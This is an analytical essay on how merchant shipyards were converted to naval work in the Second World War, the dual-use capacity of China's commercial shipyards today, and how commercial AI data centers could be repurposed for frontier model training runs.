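The escort carrier, a small aircraft carrier that protected convoys and supported landings, was the most ambitious warship that merchant yards built in large numbers. The first ones were converted merchant ships. In 1941 the US Navy turned the freighter *Mormacmail* into the carrier *Long Island* in less than three months. Later it used hulls that yards had begun as freighters, and in 1942 it rebuilt four of its fast oilers as carriers, although it was also short of oilers.

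In the early summer of 1942 Henry Kaiser, a construction contractor who had gone into shipbuilding, offered to build a hundred escort carriers in a year. Roosevelt was interested, and the government ordered fifty. According to Oldham (2003), in *Kaiser shipyard in Vancouver launches its first escort aircraft carrier*, Kaiser built them all in Vancouver, Washington, in a yard that had opened early that year. The yard had already begun building thirty tank landing ships (LSTs).

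The ships, known as the *Casablanca* class, were based on a fast cargo-ship design, but Kaiser built them as carriers from the start. Navypedia gives their standard displacement as 8,188 tons. Each had one 5-inch gun, smaller anti-aircraft guns and room for 27 aircraft. They had piston steam engines instead of turbines, which gave them a speed of 19 knots. Air & Space Magazine's *All Guts, No Glory* describes them as just over half the length of an *Essex*-class carrier and half as fast.

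Navypedia also lists the keel-laying, launch and commissioning dates of all fifty ships, from which the building times follow.

| Ship | Place in the series | Days on the slip | Days fitting out | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Casablanca* | 1st | 153 | 94 | 247 |
| *Tripoli* | 10th | 213 | 59 | 272 |
| *Nehenta Bay* | 20th | 131 | 36 | 167 |
| *Shamrock Bay* | 30th | 81 | 40 | 121 |
| *Lunga Point* | 40th | 83 | 33 | 116 |
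| *Munda* | 50th | 71 | 30 | 101 |

Kaiser's tenth escort carrier took longer to build than the first. The yard had laid twelve more keels before it launched *Casablanca* in April 1943, and it then had to divide labor and parts among those hulls. From July it usually laid a new keel on the day it launched a ship. Kaiser had promised "Eighteen or more by '44" and delivered nineteen by the end of 1943. The navy commissioned *Munda*, the last of the class, on July 8, 1944, exactly a year after *Casablanca*.

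A slip could launch fewer than two carriers a year at the pace of the tenth ship and five a year at the pace of the fiftieth. As at Hog Island, an estimate of output based on the early ships would have been far too low, here by a factor of three. Together the fifty ships displaced about 410,000 tons, three times the tonnage the treaties had allowed the United States for all its carriers.

Tonnage is a poor measure of how these ships compared with a fleet carrier, because they were slow and lightly built. *Liscombe Bay* sank 23 minutes after a Japanese submarine torpedoed it in November 1943. But on October 25, 1944, off the Philippine island of Samar, six of them had to face four Japanese battleships, including *Yamato*, and eight cruisers. The six carriers' only escorts were three destroyers and four destroyer escorts, including *Samuel B. Roberts*.

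Japanese cruisers sank one of the carriers, *Gambier Bay*, by gunfire, and a suicide aircraft sank *St. Lo* later that day. *Kalinin Bay* survived hits from fifteen 8-inch shells and two aircraft. *Samuel B. Roberts* and two of the destroyers were also lost. The Japanese commander withdrew, having lost three heavy cruisers. The escorts' attacks, the smoke screens and the hundreds of aircraft, many of them from other escort carriers nearby, had convinced him that he was facing a stronger force. Aircraft allowed ships built to a merchant design to seriously damage warships they could not have fought with guns.

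### Liberty ships

Kaiser had learned his methods on the Liberty ship, a standard American freighter that could carry about 10,000 tons of cargo at 11 knots. The design, based on a British one, was already old-fashioned. Its three-cylinder steam engine made 2,500 horsepower and was much like those in freighters forty years earlier. Turbines would have been more efficient, but the navy needed nearly all the turbines and gears that American factories could make, while many ordinary engineering firms could make the older engine.

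The government paid for new yards on all three coasts, and eighteen yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships. Workers did much of the construction away from the slips where they assembled the hulls. They built large sections in shops and on open ground behind the slips, often upside down because welding downward was easier. Cranes then lifted the sections into place.

Welding also let yards hire inexperienced workers. Riveters served long apprenticeships, but a yard could teach someone to make one kind of weld in weeks. Most of the workers had never built a ship, and many were women.

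Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* notes that these yards were quite small, unlike Hog Island, but typically had dozens of cranes, extensive workshops and huge storage areas.

The first Liberty ship, *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days to build. By 1943 Kaiser's yards were building a ship in less than 60 days, and all American yards together delivered an average of 3.4 a day. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel. This was a publicity stunt, for which the workers had prepared unusually large sections in advance.

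### How much the yards learned

Economists have used the Liberty ships for decades as an example of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers become more productive simply by repeating a task. The usual formula is:

hours for ship number *n* = hours for the first ship × *n*^(−*b*)

*b* measures how fast the yard learns. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of the total number of ships built cuts the labor per ship by about 20 percent, and the hundredth ship needs about 23 percent as much labor as the first.

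The effect of experience is hard to isolate because the yards were changing in other ways at the same time. If a yard doubles its cranes while building its first hundred ships, the hours per ship fall because of both the cranes and the experience. An economist who knows only how many ships the yard built will attribute the whole improvement to experience.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records from the National Archives to measure investment and ship quality. Estimates of the rate of learning were sensitive to the new investment data. Thompson also found evidence that the yards increased productivity partly by sacrificing quality.

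The best-known quality problem was cracking. Some Liberty ships developed serious fractures, and in January 1943 a new tanker from another Kaiser yard, *Schenectady*, broke almost in two in calm water beside the dock. Naval Gazing blames design flaws and poor welding. In a riveted hull a crack often stopped at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it could continue into the next plate. Small design changes largely solved the problem.

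Experience was also only part of the explanation elsewhere in American war production. Across a wide range of military goods, it accounted for about half the fall in costs, and general improvement over time accounted for the rest. Among aircraft factories, productivity rose most in those already working close to their limits when new orders came in, which suggests that managers looked hardest for better methods when they had no spare capacity.

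Which of these explanations is right matters for estimating a rival's latent capacity, because a foreign observer can see at least some of the new cranes and workshops but cannot easily see how much a workforce has learned. If investment accounted for more of the improvement than economists once thought, outsiders had a better chance of predicting it.

Earlier studies had reported that the Liberty yards lost what they had learned quite quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used better data and found much less forgetting, perhaps none. But the yards were building ships throughout the few years it studied, so the result does not contradict the experience of the British turret works, which lost skilled people during long gaps between orders.

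### Japan and the cost to trade

Japan also turned merchant ships into carriers. JICPOA's *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding*, an American intelligence study based on captured Japanese announcements, lists seven that began as passenger liners. Two, *Junyo* and *Hiyo*, were large carriers that served with the main fleet. The Japanese government had subsidized both as liners with conversion in mind. The other five were smaller, and American submarines sank four of them between December 1943 and November 1944.

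The seven liners totaled about 140,000 gross tons, little more than 2 percent of Japan's merchant fleet of 6 million tons. They were among its best ships, but taking them out of trade did not cripple the economy. Requisitioning was a much larger burden, because at the start of the war the army and navy were using more than half the fleet to carry troops and supplies. American submarines and aircraft then sank ships far faster than Japan could replace them. By the end of the war, Japan had less than 2 million tons left.

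Japanese yards reacted late. JICPOA's counts of new ships, which include estimates for the last two months of 1944, show how quickly the program changed:

| Year | Destroyers announced | Anti-submarine vessels announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 9 | 14 |
| 1942 | 11 | 50 |
| 1943 | 11 | 119 |
| 1944 | 26 | 218 |

Most of the anti-submarine vessels were small, and many came from minor firms such as Fukuoka Shipbuilding and Iron. Japan's merchant yards could therefore build such vessels as Canada's had, but they built most of them after 1942. Japan lost about 55 destroyers by the end of 1943, while the navy announced only 23 new ones. In 1944 the navy turned to the smaller, simpler *Matsu* class of about 1,000 tons, which made up 21 of the 26 destroyers announced that year. It lost about 55 more destroyers that same year. JICPOA considered the priority given to escorts a major factor in the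 navy's decline, although without escorts Japan would have lost its freighters and tankers even sooner.

Japan also armed fourteen merchant ships as cruisers. One of the first, *Hokoku Maru*, was lost in 1942 after a fight with a Dutch tanker and its small escort. The navy soon needed transports more than raiders. By the end of 1943 it had converted seven back and had lost five others.

Britain faced the same choice on a larger scale. Its armed merchant cruisers totaled more than 800,000 gross tons, about a twentieth of its merchant fleet, and the fifteen that were lost accounted for some 227,000 tons. In 1943 Britain partly solved the problem when it began fitting flight decks to grain ships and tankers. These nineteen ships each carried three or four aircraft and still delivered most of their normal cargo, but they were much less capable than escort carriers.

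The United States could spare so many hulls and slips for naval work because it was building merchant ships even faster. Japan had no such surplus, so each liner or slip it turned over to the navy worsened its shipping shortage.

### What merchant yards could supply in a year or two

The closest wartime equivalent of breakout time is the time from a government's decision to the first ship in service, which varied widely between ship types.

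| Type | Decision or order | First in service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British armed merchant cruiser | August 1939 | September 1939 | 3 weeks |
| British corvette | July 1939 | April 1940 | 9 months |
| American tank landing ship | November 1941 | Late 1942 | About a year |
| *Casablanca*-class carrier | Summer 1942 | July 1943 | About 13 months |
| American destroyer escort | August 1941 | January 1943 | 17 months |

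Large numbers took only a little longer. Kaiser delivered all fifty carriers within about two years of making his offer. Merchant yards and newcomers could therefore supply escorts, landing ships and small carriers in quantity within two years. All of these ships had modest engines, little or no side armor, and guns that did not need heavy turrets.

Destroyers were near the limit of what such builders could do. Consolidated Steel, which had little experience of shipbuilding, received an order in September 1940 to build destroyers at Orange, Texas. The first, *Aulick*, entered service just over two years later, in October 1942, but the company could rely on American industry for turbines, gears and guns. In Canada, where the corvette program had gone well, Halifax Shipyards laid down *Micmac*, the first destroyer built in the country, in May 1942. It entered service in September 1945, after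 Japan had surrendered.

Specialist yards continued to build the cruisers and battleships, and no merchant yard completed a battleship. Even Cramp, an old specialist yard in Philadelphia that had closed in 1927, took until December 1943 to deliver its first light cruiser, *Miami*, after reopening in 1940.

A government planning a breakout with merchant yards would therefore have gained many useful ships, but hardly any of the kind that the treaties limited most strictly. It could have strengthened its position in a long war, especially against submarines, and added considerable air power with enough escort carriers. Its rivals would have had trouble estimating the result from its peacetime industry, since some of the yards might not have been built yet, as Kaiser's yard at Vancouver had not been when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

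## China's commercial shipyards today

Chinese yards now build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, and American yards build almost none. China might need its yards in a war to enlarge its fleet, replace lost ships and repair damaged ones. It would not need them to evade a treaty limit, because no treaty limits either country's navy.

### Shares of world output

The figures below are from Japan Ship Exporters’ Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*.

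| Builder | Completed in 2025 (million gross tons) | Share of completions | Share of new orders, 2025 | Share of unfinished orders, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38.0 | 52.6% | 66.0% | 65.1% |
| South Korea | 19.9 | 27.6% | 19.6% | 20.3% |
| Japan | 10.1 | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| All others | 2.2 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

*Charting a New Course* (Funaiole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, put the U.S. share of world shipbuilding at 0.11 percent in 2024 and "effectively none" in 2025. Other counts of the Asian shares differ slightly. China, South Korea and Japan built 91 percent of the 2025 total, according to UNCTAD's data page *Maritime and other transport* (2026). China's industry ministry claims 56 percent for China alone, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Continued Shipbuilding Dominance in 2025 Raking in Most Orders*.

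China's share will probably rise. At the end of 2025 it had 204 million gross tons of unfinished orders, more than five years' work at that year's pace. In the first half of 2026 it won 72 percent of new orders, according to PortNews' *China takes 72% of first-half shipbuilding orders, South Korea 19%* (2026). That figure is in compensated gross tons, which give more weight to ships that take more work to build.

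Britain had also dominated world shipbuilding before the First World War, but lost much of its capacity when orders dried up. China handled its own slump differently. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the number of active Chinese yards grew from 46 in 2000 to 296 in 2010. When world demand collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, the government let many small yards fail but directed money to a list of favored ones. Naval contracts, which British yards had mostly lacked in the 1920s, also helped keep the large yards busy.

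### Where the 230-to-1 ratio comes from

Politicians and analysts often say that China has more than 230 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. The figure comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that circulated online in 2023. The slide put China's capacity at about 23.25 million tons and US capacity at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. The navy confirmed to Trevithick (*Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*) that the slide was genuine. A spokesperson said analysts had used public sources, including commercial shipbuilding data, and had not intended a deep study of the industry.

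The tons on the slide are gross tons, the unit for merchant ships, so the ratio mostly compares the two countries' output of tankers, freighters and container ships. Trevithick nevertheless opens by saying Chinese builders are over 200 times more capable of producing surface warships and submarines. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* cites the ratio in a passage about the two navies' warships.

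The 230-to-1 ratio between Chinese and American shipbuilding does not hold for warships. According to Funaiole and colleagues, China's four main naval shipbuilding centers launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, totaling more than 550,000 tons of displacement, or about 110,000 tons a year. At that ratio, American yards would have launched less than 500 tons of warships a year, but a single modern American destroyer displaces more than 9,000 tons.

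The slide's "capacity" figure of 23.25 million gross tons also looks more like one year's output than a maximum. Chinese yards could build more than that, since they averaged 27 million gross tons of merchant ships a year from 2019 to 2024 and built 38 million in 2025. The American attaché in Tokyo in 1937, by contrast, had tried to estimate a maximum.

The ratio is also unstable, because the American figure is so small. If American yards had built one more container ship of 50,000 gross tons, the ratio would have fallen by about a third. American merchant output was close to zero in 2025, so using that year's figure would make the ratio enormous, even though American yards were building destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers at the time.

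The slide also put naval work at more than 70 percent of Chinese shipbuilding revenue, but Trevithick could not determine how the analysts calculated this. The figure is hard to reconcile with Funaiole and colleagues, who report that military work made up 23 percent of 2023 revenue at the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state company that builds virtually all of China's modern warships. The share for the whole industry should be even lower, since the other yards do little naval work.

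The gap in merchant shipbuilding is very large, but the slide cannot show how many more warships China could build in a war. That depends partly on how closely China's merchant and naval yards are connected.

### Yards that build for both markets

Funaiole and colleagues classified the 307 Chinese yards active between 2019 and 2024 by their ties to the military, using shipping databases, company records and satellite photographs.

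| Type of yard | Number | Merchant output, 2019–2024 (million gross tons) | Share of Chinese output | Share built for foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC yards that build warships | 12 | 28.1 | 17% | 75% |
| Other CSSC yards | 23 | 37.5 | 23% | 76% |
| Yards of other state-owned companies | 46 | 39.3 | 24% | 58% |
| Private and foreign-owned yards | 226 | 59.3 | 36% | 71% |

Only 17 percent of China's merchant output therefore came from yards that also build warships. If the slide had counted only that output, its ratio would have been about 40 to 1.

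The best-known site for building both warships and commercial ships is Changxing Island, near Shanghai, where CSSC has moved two of its main yards, Jiangnan and Hudong-Zhonghua. The combined base will be 7.7 kilometers long. China built its third aircraft carrier, *Fujian*, there, next to container ships for Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping line. China might one day use the carrier in an attack on Taiwan. CSSC is also spending $2.3 billion to enlarge a similar base on Longxue Island in Guangzhou, and its Dalian yard builds both warships and commercial ships.

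At such sites, naval and merchant ships share docks and steel supplies, and the company can move workers and methods between the two kinds of work. Jiangnan's chief engineer has publicly urged the industry to apply civilian shipbuilding methods to military work. CSSC can also reassign whole yards. In 2016 one of its predecessors transferred the assets of a large merchant yard at Qingdao to Wuchang, which builds submarines.

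Some suppliers also serve both the commercial and naval markets. Between 2001 and 2022, Chinese factories built at least 528 diesel engines for the navy under license from the European firms MTU and SEMT Pielstick. European rules permitted this because the engines also had civilian uses.

Chinese shipyards earn a great deal from foreign customers. In 2024 QatarEnergy ordered 18 gas carriers from Hudong-Zhonghua for nearly $6 billion. Funaiole and colleagues estimate that CSSC earned at least $66 billion from ship exports between 2019 and 2024, but they assumed that its share of China's ship exports matched its 40 percent share of output. They argue that this revenue effectively subsidizes the navy. In later testimony to Congress, Funaiole was more careful, saying that nobody can trace individual payments and that the money "likely" helps to cover the yards' shared fixed costs. Even this weaker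 claim matters, because fixed costs ruined Beardmore's naval yard in the 1920s.

The National Interest's *China's Naval Shipbuilding Sets Sail* reports widespread skepticism among industry experts about the efficiency of building naval and commercial ships in the same yards. One called the combination "not a good mix operationally". The experts pointed to differences in security, standards, engineering, propulsion and building times. Funaiole accepts that mixing the two may make individual yards less efficient, but thinks the government has decided that the strategic benefits are worth it.

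China also prepares merchant ships for military use. Since 2015, its technical standards have required new civilian ships to meet military specifications, although some Chinese companies complain about the cost. The Washington treaty had banned nearly all such preparation in peacetime. The Chinese army has practiced landings with civilian roll-on/roll-off ships, which normally carry cars and trucks but can also carry military vehicles.

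### Repairs and replacements in a war

China's commercial yards would probably help soonest by repairing damaged warships. Repairs require a dock, cranes, steel plate and welders, all of which a merchant yard already has. According to a 2023 U.S. Navy slide, China has more than 50 drydocks that could physically hold an aircraft carrier.

The United States has trouble maintaining its fleet even in peacetime. According to Trevithick, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it in November 2022. In 2021, Congress's audit office warned that the navy had not needed to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War.

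The yards could also replace wartime losses. Funaiole and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders might expect to win a long war despite heavy losses because China could replace and repair ships much faster than the United States could. Even if wrong, this belief could make them more willing to start a war. War would also free some building space, because about three-quarters of the merchant tonnage from CSSC's warship yards goes to foreign buyers, many of whom would presumably cancel their orders or be unable to collect their ships.

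The main objection is that hulls are unlikely to be the bottleneck. A modern destroyer depends on missiles, radars, sonars and the computers that connect them, much as *Southampton* depended on gun mountings and fire control. A yard that builds bulk carriers makes none of this equipment. Missiles could run short even if no new ships were built, because the surviving fleet would be firing them. Gross tonnage does not indicate how quickly the specialist factories could expand, and satellite photographs show hulls in a dock much more clearly than the output of a radar plant.

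Engines used to be a serious weakness for China's navy. Its first warships with gas turbines relied on General Electric technology. After the United States restricted such exports in 1989, China licensed a Ukrainian turbine in 1993 and developed its own version, which at first needed foreign cooling blades. In 2018 the US Defense Department judged that China had become almost self-sufficient in naval gas turbines, so a foreign embargo would do less harm than it would have twenty years ago. But large merchant ships mostly use low-speed diesels, and the factories that supply them could not simply switch to making turbines for destroyers. The United States had a similar problem in 1942, when a shortage of turbines and gears delayed its destroyer escorts.

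Many of the yards would also need time to prepare. According to Funaiole and colleagues, yards owned by state companies other than CSSC lack the facilities, security arrangements and security-cleared staff for sensitive military projects. A shortage of trained crews could be another limit, because a navy that loses a ship in battle often loses much of its crew.

Finally, an enemy could attack the yards. Japan could not reach American shipyards in 1941, but American missiles and bombers could reach Shanghai, Guangzhou and Dalian, where China's warship yards do most of their merchant work. Large docks are also hard to hide or move. However, striking the mainland of a nuclear-armed country would be a grave escalation, and an American president might decide against it.

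The merchant yards would be most valuable in a long war, provided they survived it. A war of a few weeks would end before either side could build a new destroyer, so China would benefit mainly from repairs and from civilian ships it had already prepared. In a war of one or two years, it could probably build many transports, small escorts and simple vessels for drones, as American and Canadian merchant yards built simpler ships after 1939. Large numbers of extra destroyers would take longer, because the missile and radar factories would have to expand too.

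### What the United States has done

The United States has tried to reduce demand for Chinese ships by charging port fees on Chinese-built and Chinese-operated vessels. The fees took effect on October 14, 2025, but the US government suspended them on November 10, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi.

A year later, the United States proposed extending its suspension of port fees on Chinese-linked vessels to January 9, 2027 (Ship & Bunker, *US Proposes Extending Suspension of Port Fees on Chinese-Linked Vessels*, 2026). It made the extension official on November 10 (Schuler, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships to January 2027* that China's own fees on American ships would stay suspended until January 10.

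The threat of fees caused orders for Chinese-built ships to plunge in early 2025, but CSIS's *U.S. Policies Only Temporarily Shake China's Shipbuilding Dominance* found no lasting change in China's position. China's 72 percent share of new orders in the first half of 2026 supports that conclusion.

The main shipbuilding bill, the SHIPS for America Act, has not passed as a separate law. Introduced in December 2024, it would provide tax credits and loans for shipyards and create a fleet of 250 American-built merchant ships. The House has included parts of it in the annual defense bill for 2027. On October 29, 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the final text, 119 lawmakers asked congressional leaders to keep those parts and consider others that the House had left out (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act in Defense Bill*). *National Defense Bill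 Lacks Maritime Prosperity Zones* (Murray, 2026) reported in September that the defense bill also omitted a separate proposal for "maritime prosperity zones" to attract investment.

These measures are unlikely to make the United States a rival to China soon. Funaiole and colleagues calculate that the country would need to build nearly fifty times its 2024 output to reach even 5 percent of the world market. In its February 2026 Maritime Action Plan, the White House acknowledged that the United States could not expand its shipbuilding industry fast enough by itself.

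The US government is therefore relying on its allies. The South Korean company Hanwha bought a shipyard in Philadelphia for $100 million in December 2024 and later announced a $5 billion expansion. Another Korean builder, HD Hyundai, agreed in June 2025 to build container ships with Tampa Ship in Florida. Funaiole reports that Japanese firms are also investing in American yards and training.

Building American warships in allied yards abroad would be faster but politically harder. US law generally forbids it unless the president grants a waiver, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee sought to remove the president's power to grant one (Barrett, 2026, *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards*).

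The allies also have little spare capacity. Japan plans to double its capacity to 18 million gross tons a year by 2035, according to Marina Civil's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*, but its berths are almost fully booked through 2029. In South Korea, Samsung Heavy Industries has sent some construction to yards in China because it has been short of workers and dock space.

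## How commercial data centers can be turned to training frontier AI

A data center is a building full of computer chips, with the power and cooling to run them. It can switch from commercial work to training frontier AI by running a different program on the same machines, whereas a shipyard that switched from freighters to warships had to learn to make a different product.

Companies produce frontier models, their most capable AI systems, through very large computations called training runs. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Most chips in AI data centers can do both, so the processing power, or compute, that companies have installed for paying customers is a possible reserve for training.

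### The stock of chips and its owners

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The unit is based on how many simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s. Most of the database's estimates could be about 50 percent too high or too low. Like gross tonnage, the unit measures only one property, so two fleets with the same total can perform quite differently.

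By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If annual sales grow at that rate in 2026, the total sold will pass 50 million by the end of the year.

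By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The chips are also concentrated in one country. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

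The capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 the largest was a Meta site with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. By November it was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

### What the chips do now

The companies that train frontier models used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for the five largest American developers:

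| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. Smaller developers use some of the rest, as do companies that serve freely available models. A good deal goes to other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, Meta was using roughly half its chips for such recommendations in mid-2025.

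The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while Google rents much of its compute to outside customers, so its laboratory DeepMind cannot use that share.

Only a small part of total compute goes to the final training runs for new models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute. In that case, OpenAI could have made its largest run about four times as big without adding chips, by suspending its products and other research.

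### Converting a data center, step by step

The operator first has to free the chips. A company that serves its own models can free them within hours by turning users away or slowing the service. A cloud company must wait for its tenants' contracts to end, pay the tenants to leave, or break the contracts.

However, data centers do change tenants. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its rival Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is one of the largest AI sites in the world, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and nobody had to rebuild it for Anthropic.

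The next step is to get enough chips working on one computation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes the main ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the groups regularly combine their results. In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle successive layers of the model. In tensor parallelism, chips split single calculations between them and must exchange results constantly.

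Training frontier AI in a commercial data center depends on the interconnect, the links that let many chips work together. Nvidia's racks of 72 chips have ports for 28.8 terabits per second of outside traffic, thousands of times as much as an ordinary business internet connection. But inference usually needs fast links only within a small group of chips, so an owner who built a site purely for inference may have saved money on the switches and cables between racks. Adding them later could take weeks or months.

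Moving the training data is easier. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At four bytes each, that is about 59 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 hours. Image and video data take longer to move.

The operator then loads the training software. An experienced team can start a tested program on familiar chips within hours or days. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips need different software, so moving a large run from one maker's chips to another's could take the same team weeks or months.

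Keeping the run going is harder than starting it. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every five minutes, and in ordinary training one failed chip can stop all the others. Google researchers simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), deliberately assuming a high failure rate. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

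| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure stops the run | 72% | 27% |
| The run continues on the remaining chips after a pause | 88% | 58% |
| Eight groups train separately and share results | 98% | 88% |

A developer that has already trained at a similar scale will have methods for handling failures. A newcomer would have to develop them during the run, while failures delayed it.

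| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Stop serving users on a company's own chips | Hours |
| Copy a large text dataset | Hours to days |
| Start tested software on familiar chips | Hours to days |
| Adapt the software to another maker's chips | Weeks to months |
| Add missing links between racks | Weeks to months |
| Install new chips in a finished building | Weeks to three months |
| Build a new data center in the United States | About two years |

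CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install new chips in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Some projects are much faster. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had its first phase running in 13 months, and xAI built the original Colossus in just over four. Only these last two times come from actual projects, and the others are rough judgments.

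### How long a training run takes

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Its length depends on the number of chips, their top speed and how much of that speed the run achieves:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed × share achieved)

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Frontier runs achieve 40 to 70 percent of top speed, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. At 40 percent, the data center performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

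| Size of run (FLOP) | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 | 290 days | 29 days |

The training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest that Epoch AI lists. Companies now disclose little about their runs, and newer ones may well be larger.

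The longest run in the table, at 290 days, is barely practical. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, since chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can catch up. If failures took up 12 percent of the run, it would last about 330 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time by up to half, because an H100 does it twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

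The 100,000 chips in this example are 0.6 percent of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 alone has three times as many chips as the example. A company or government would therefore need to convert only a small part of the world's chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and one very large site for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

### Chips and sites that train poorly

A chip that serves a model has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A chip that trains a model also has to hold the planned adjustments, a record of earlier ones and many intermediate results, which together can take several times as much memory as the parameters. Chips with little memory or slow links are therefore much worse at training than one would expect from their speed. Amazon's Inferentia line, for example, was designed for inference. Chips that run fastest with numbers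 stored in very few bits were also designed for inference, because such numbers are often precise enough for serving a model but harder to train with.

Inferentia is an exception among the chips Epoch AI counts. Nvidia's main data center chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium all handle both training and inference. But the stock of chips is becoming better suited to inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. An outsider who assumed that training capacity had grown as fast as the number of users the industry could serve would overestimate the growth in training capacity.

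Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data center as large, but no longer big enough for frontier training. Based on the figures for Abilene, such a site can hold the equivalent of roughly 125,000 H100s. It could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks, so it could matter a good deal if a government wanted to limit runs of that size.

Some training also needs a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that producing the attempts usually takes more chip time than adjusting the model. The chips that produce the attempts can use a version of the model a few steps out of date, so they don't need fast links to the other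 chips.

In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model called INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines in scattered locations generated attempts at problems, and other machines used the results to adjust the model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model. A data center built for inference is useful for this kind of training with almost no changes, even if its network connections are poor.

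### Training across several sites

If no single site is large enough, a developer can try to combine several. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI estimated what a training run would need if it were spread across 23 hypothetical data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, which is 100 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Each site would work on its share of the data for about five seconds and then exchange results with the others.

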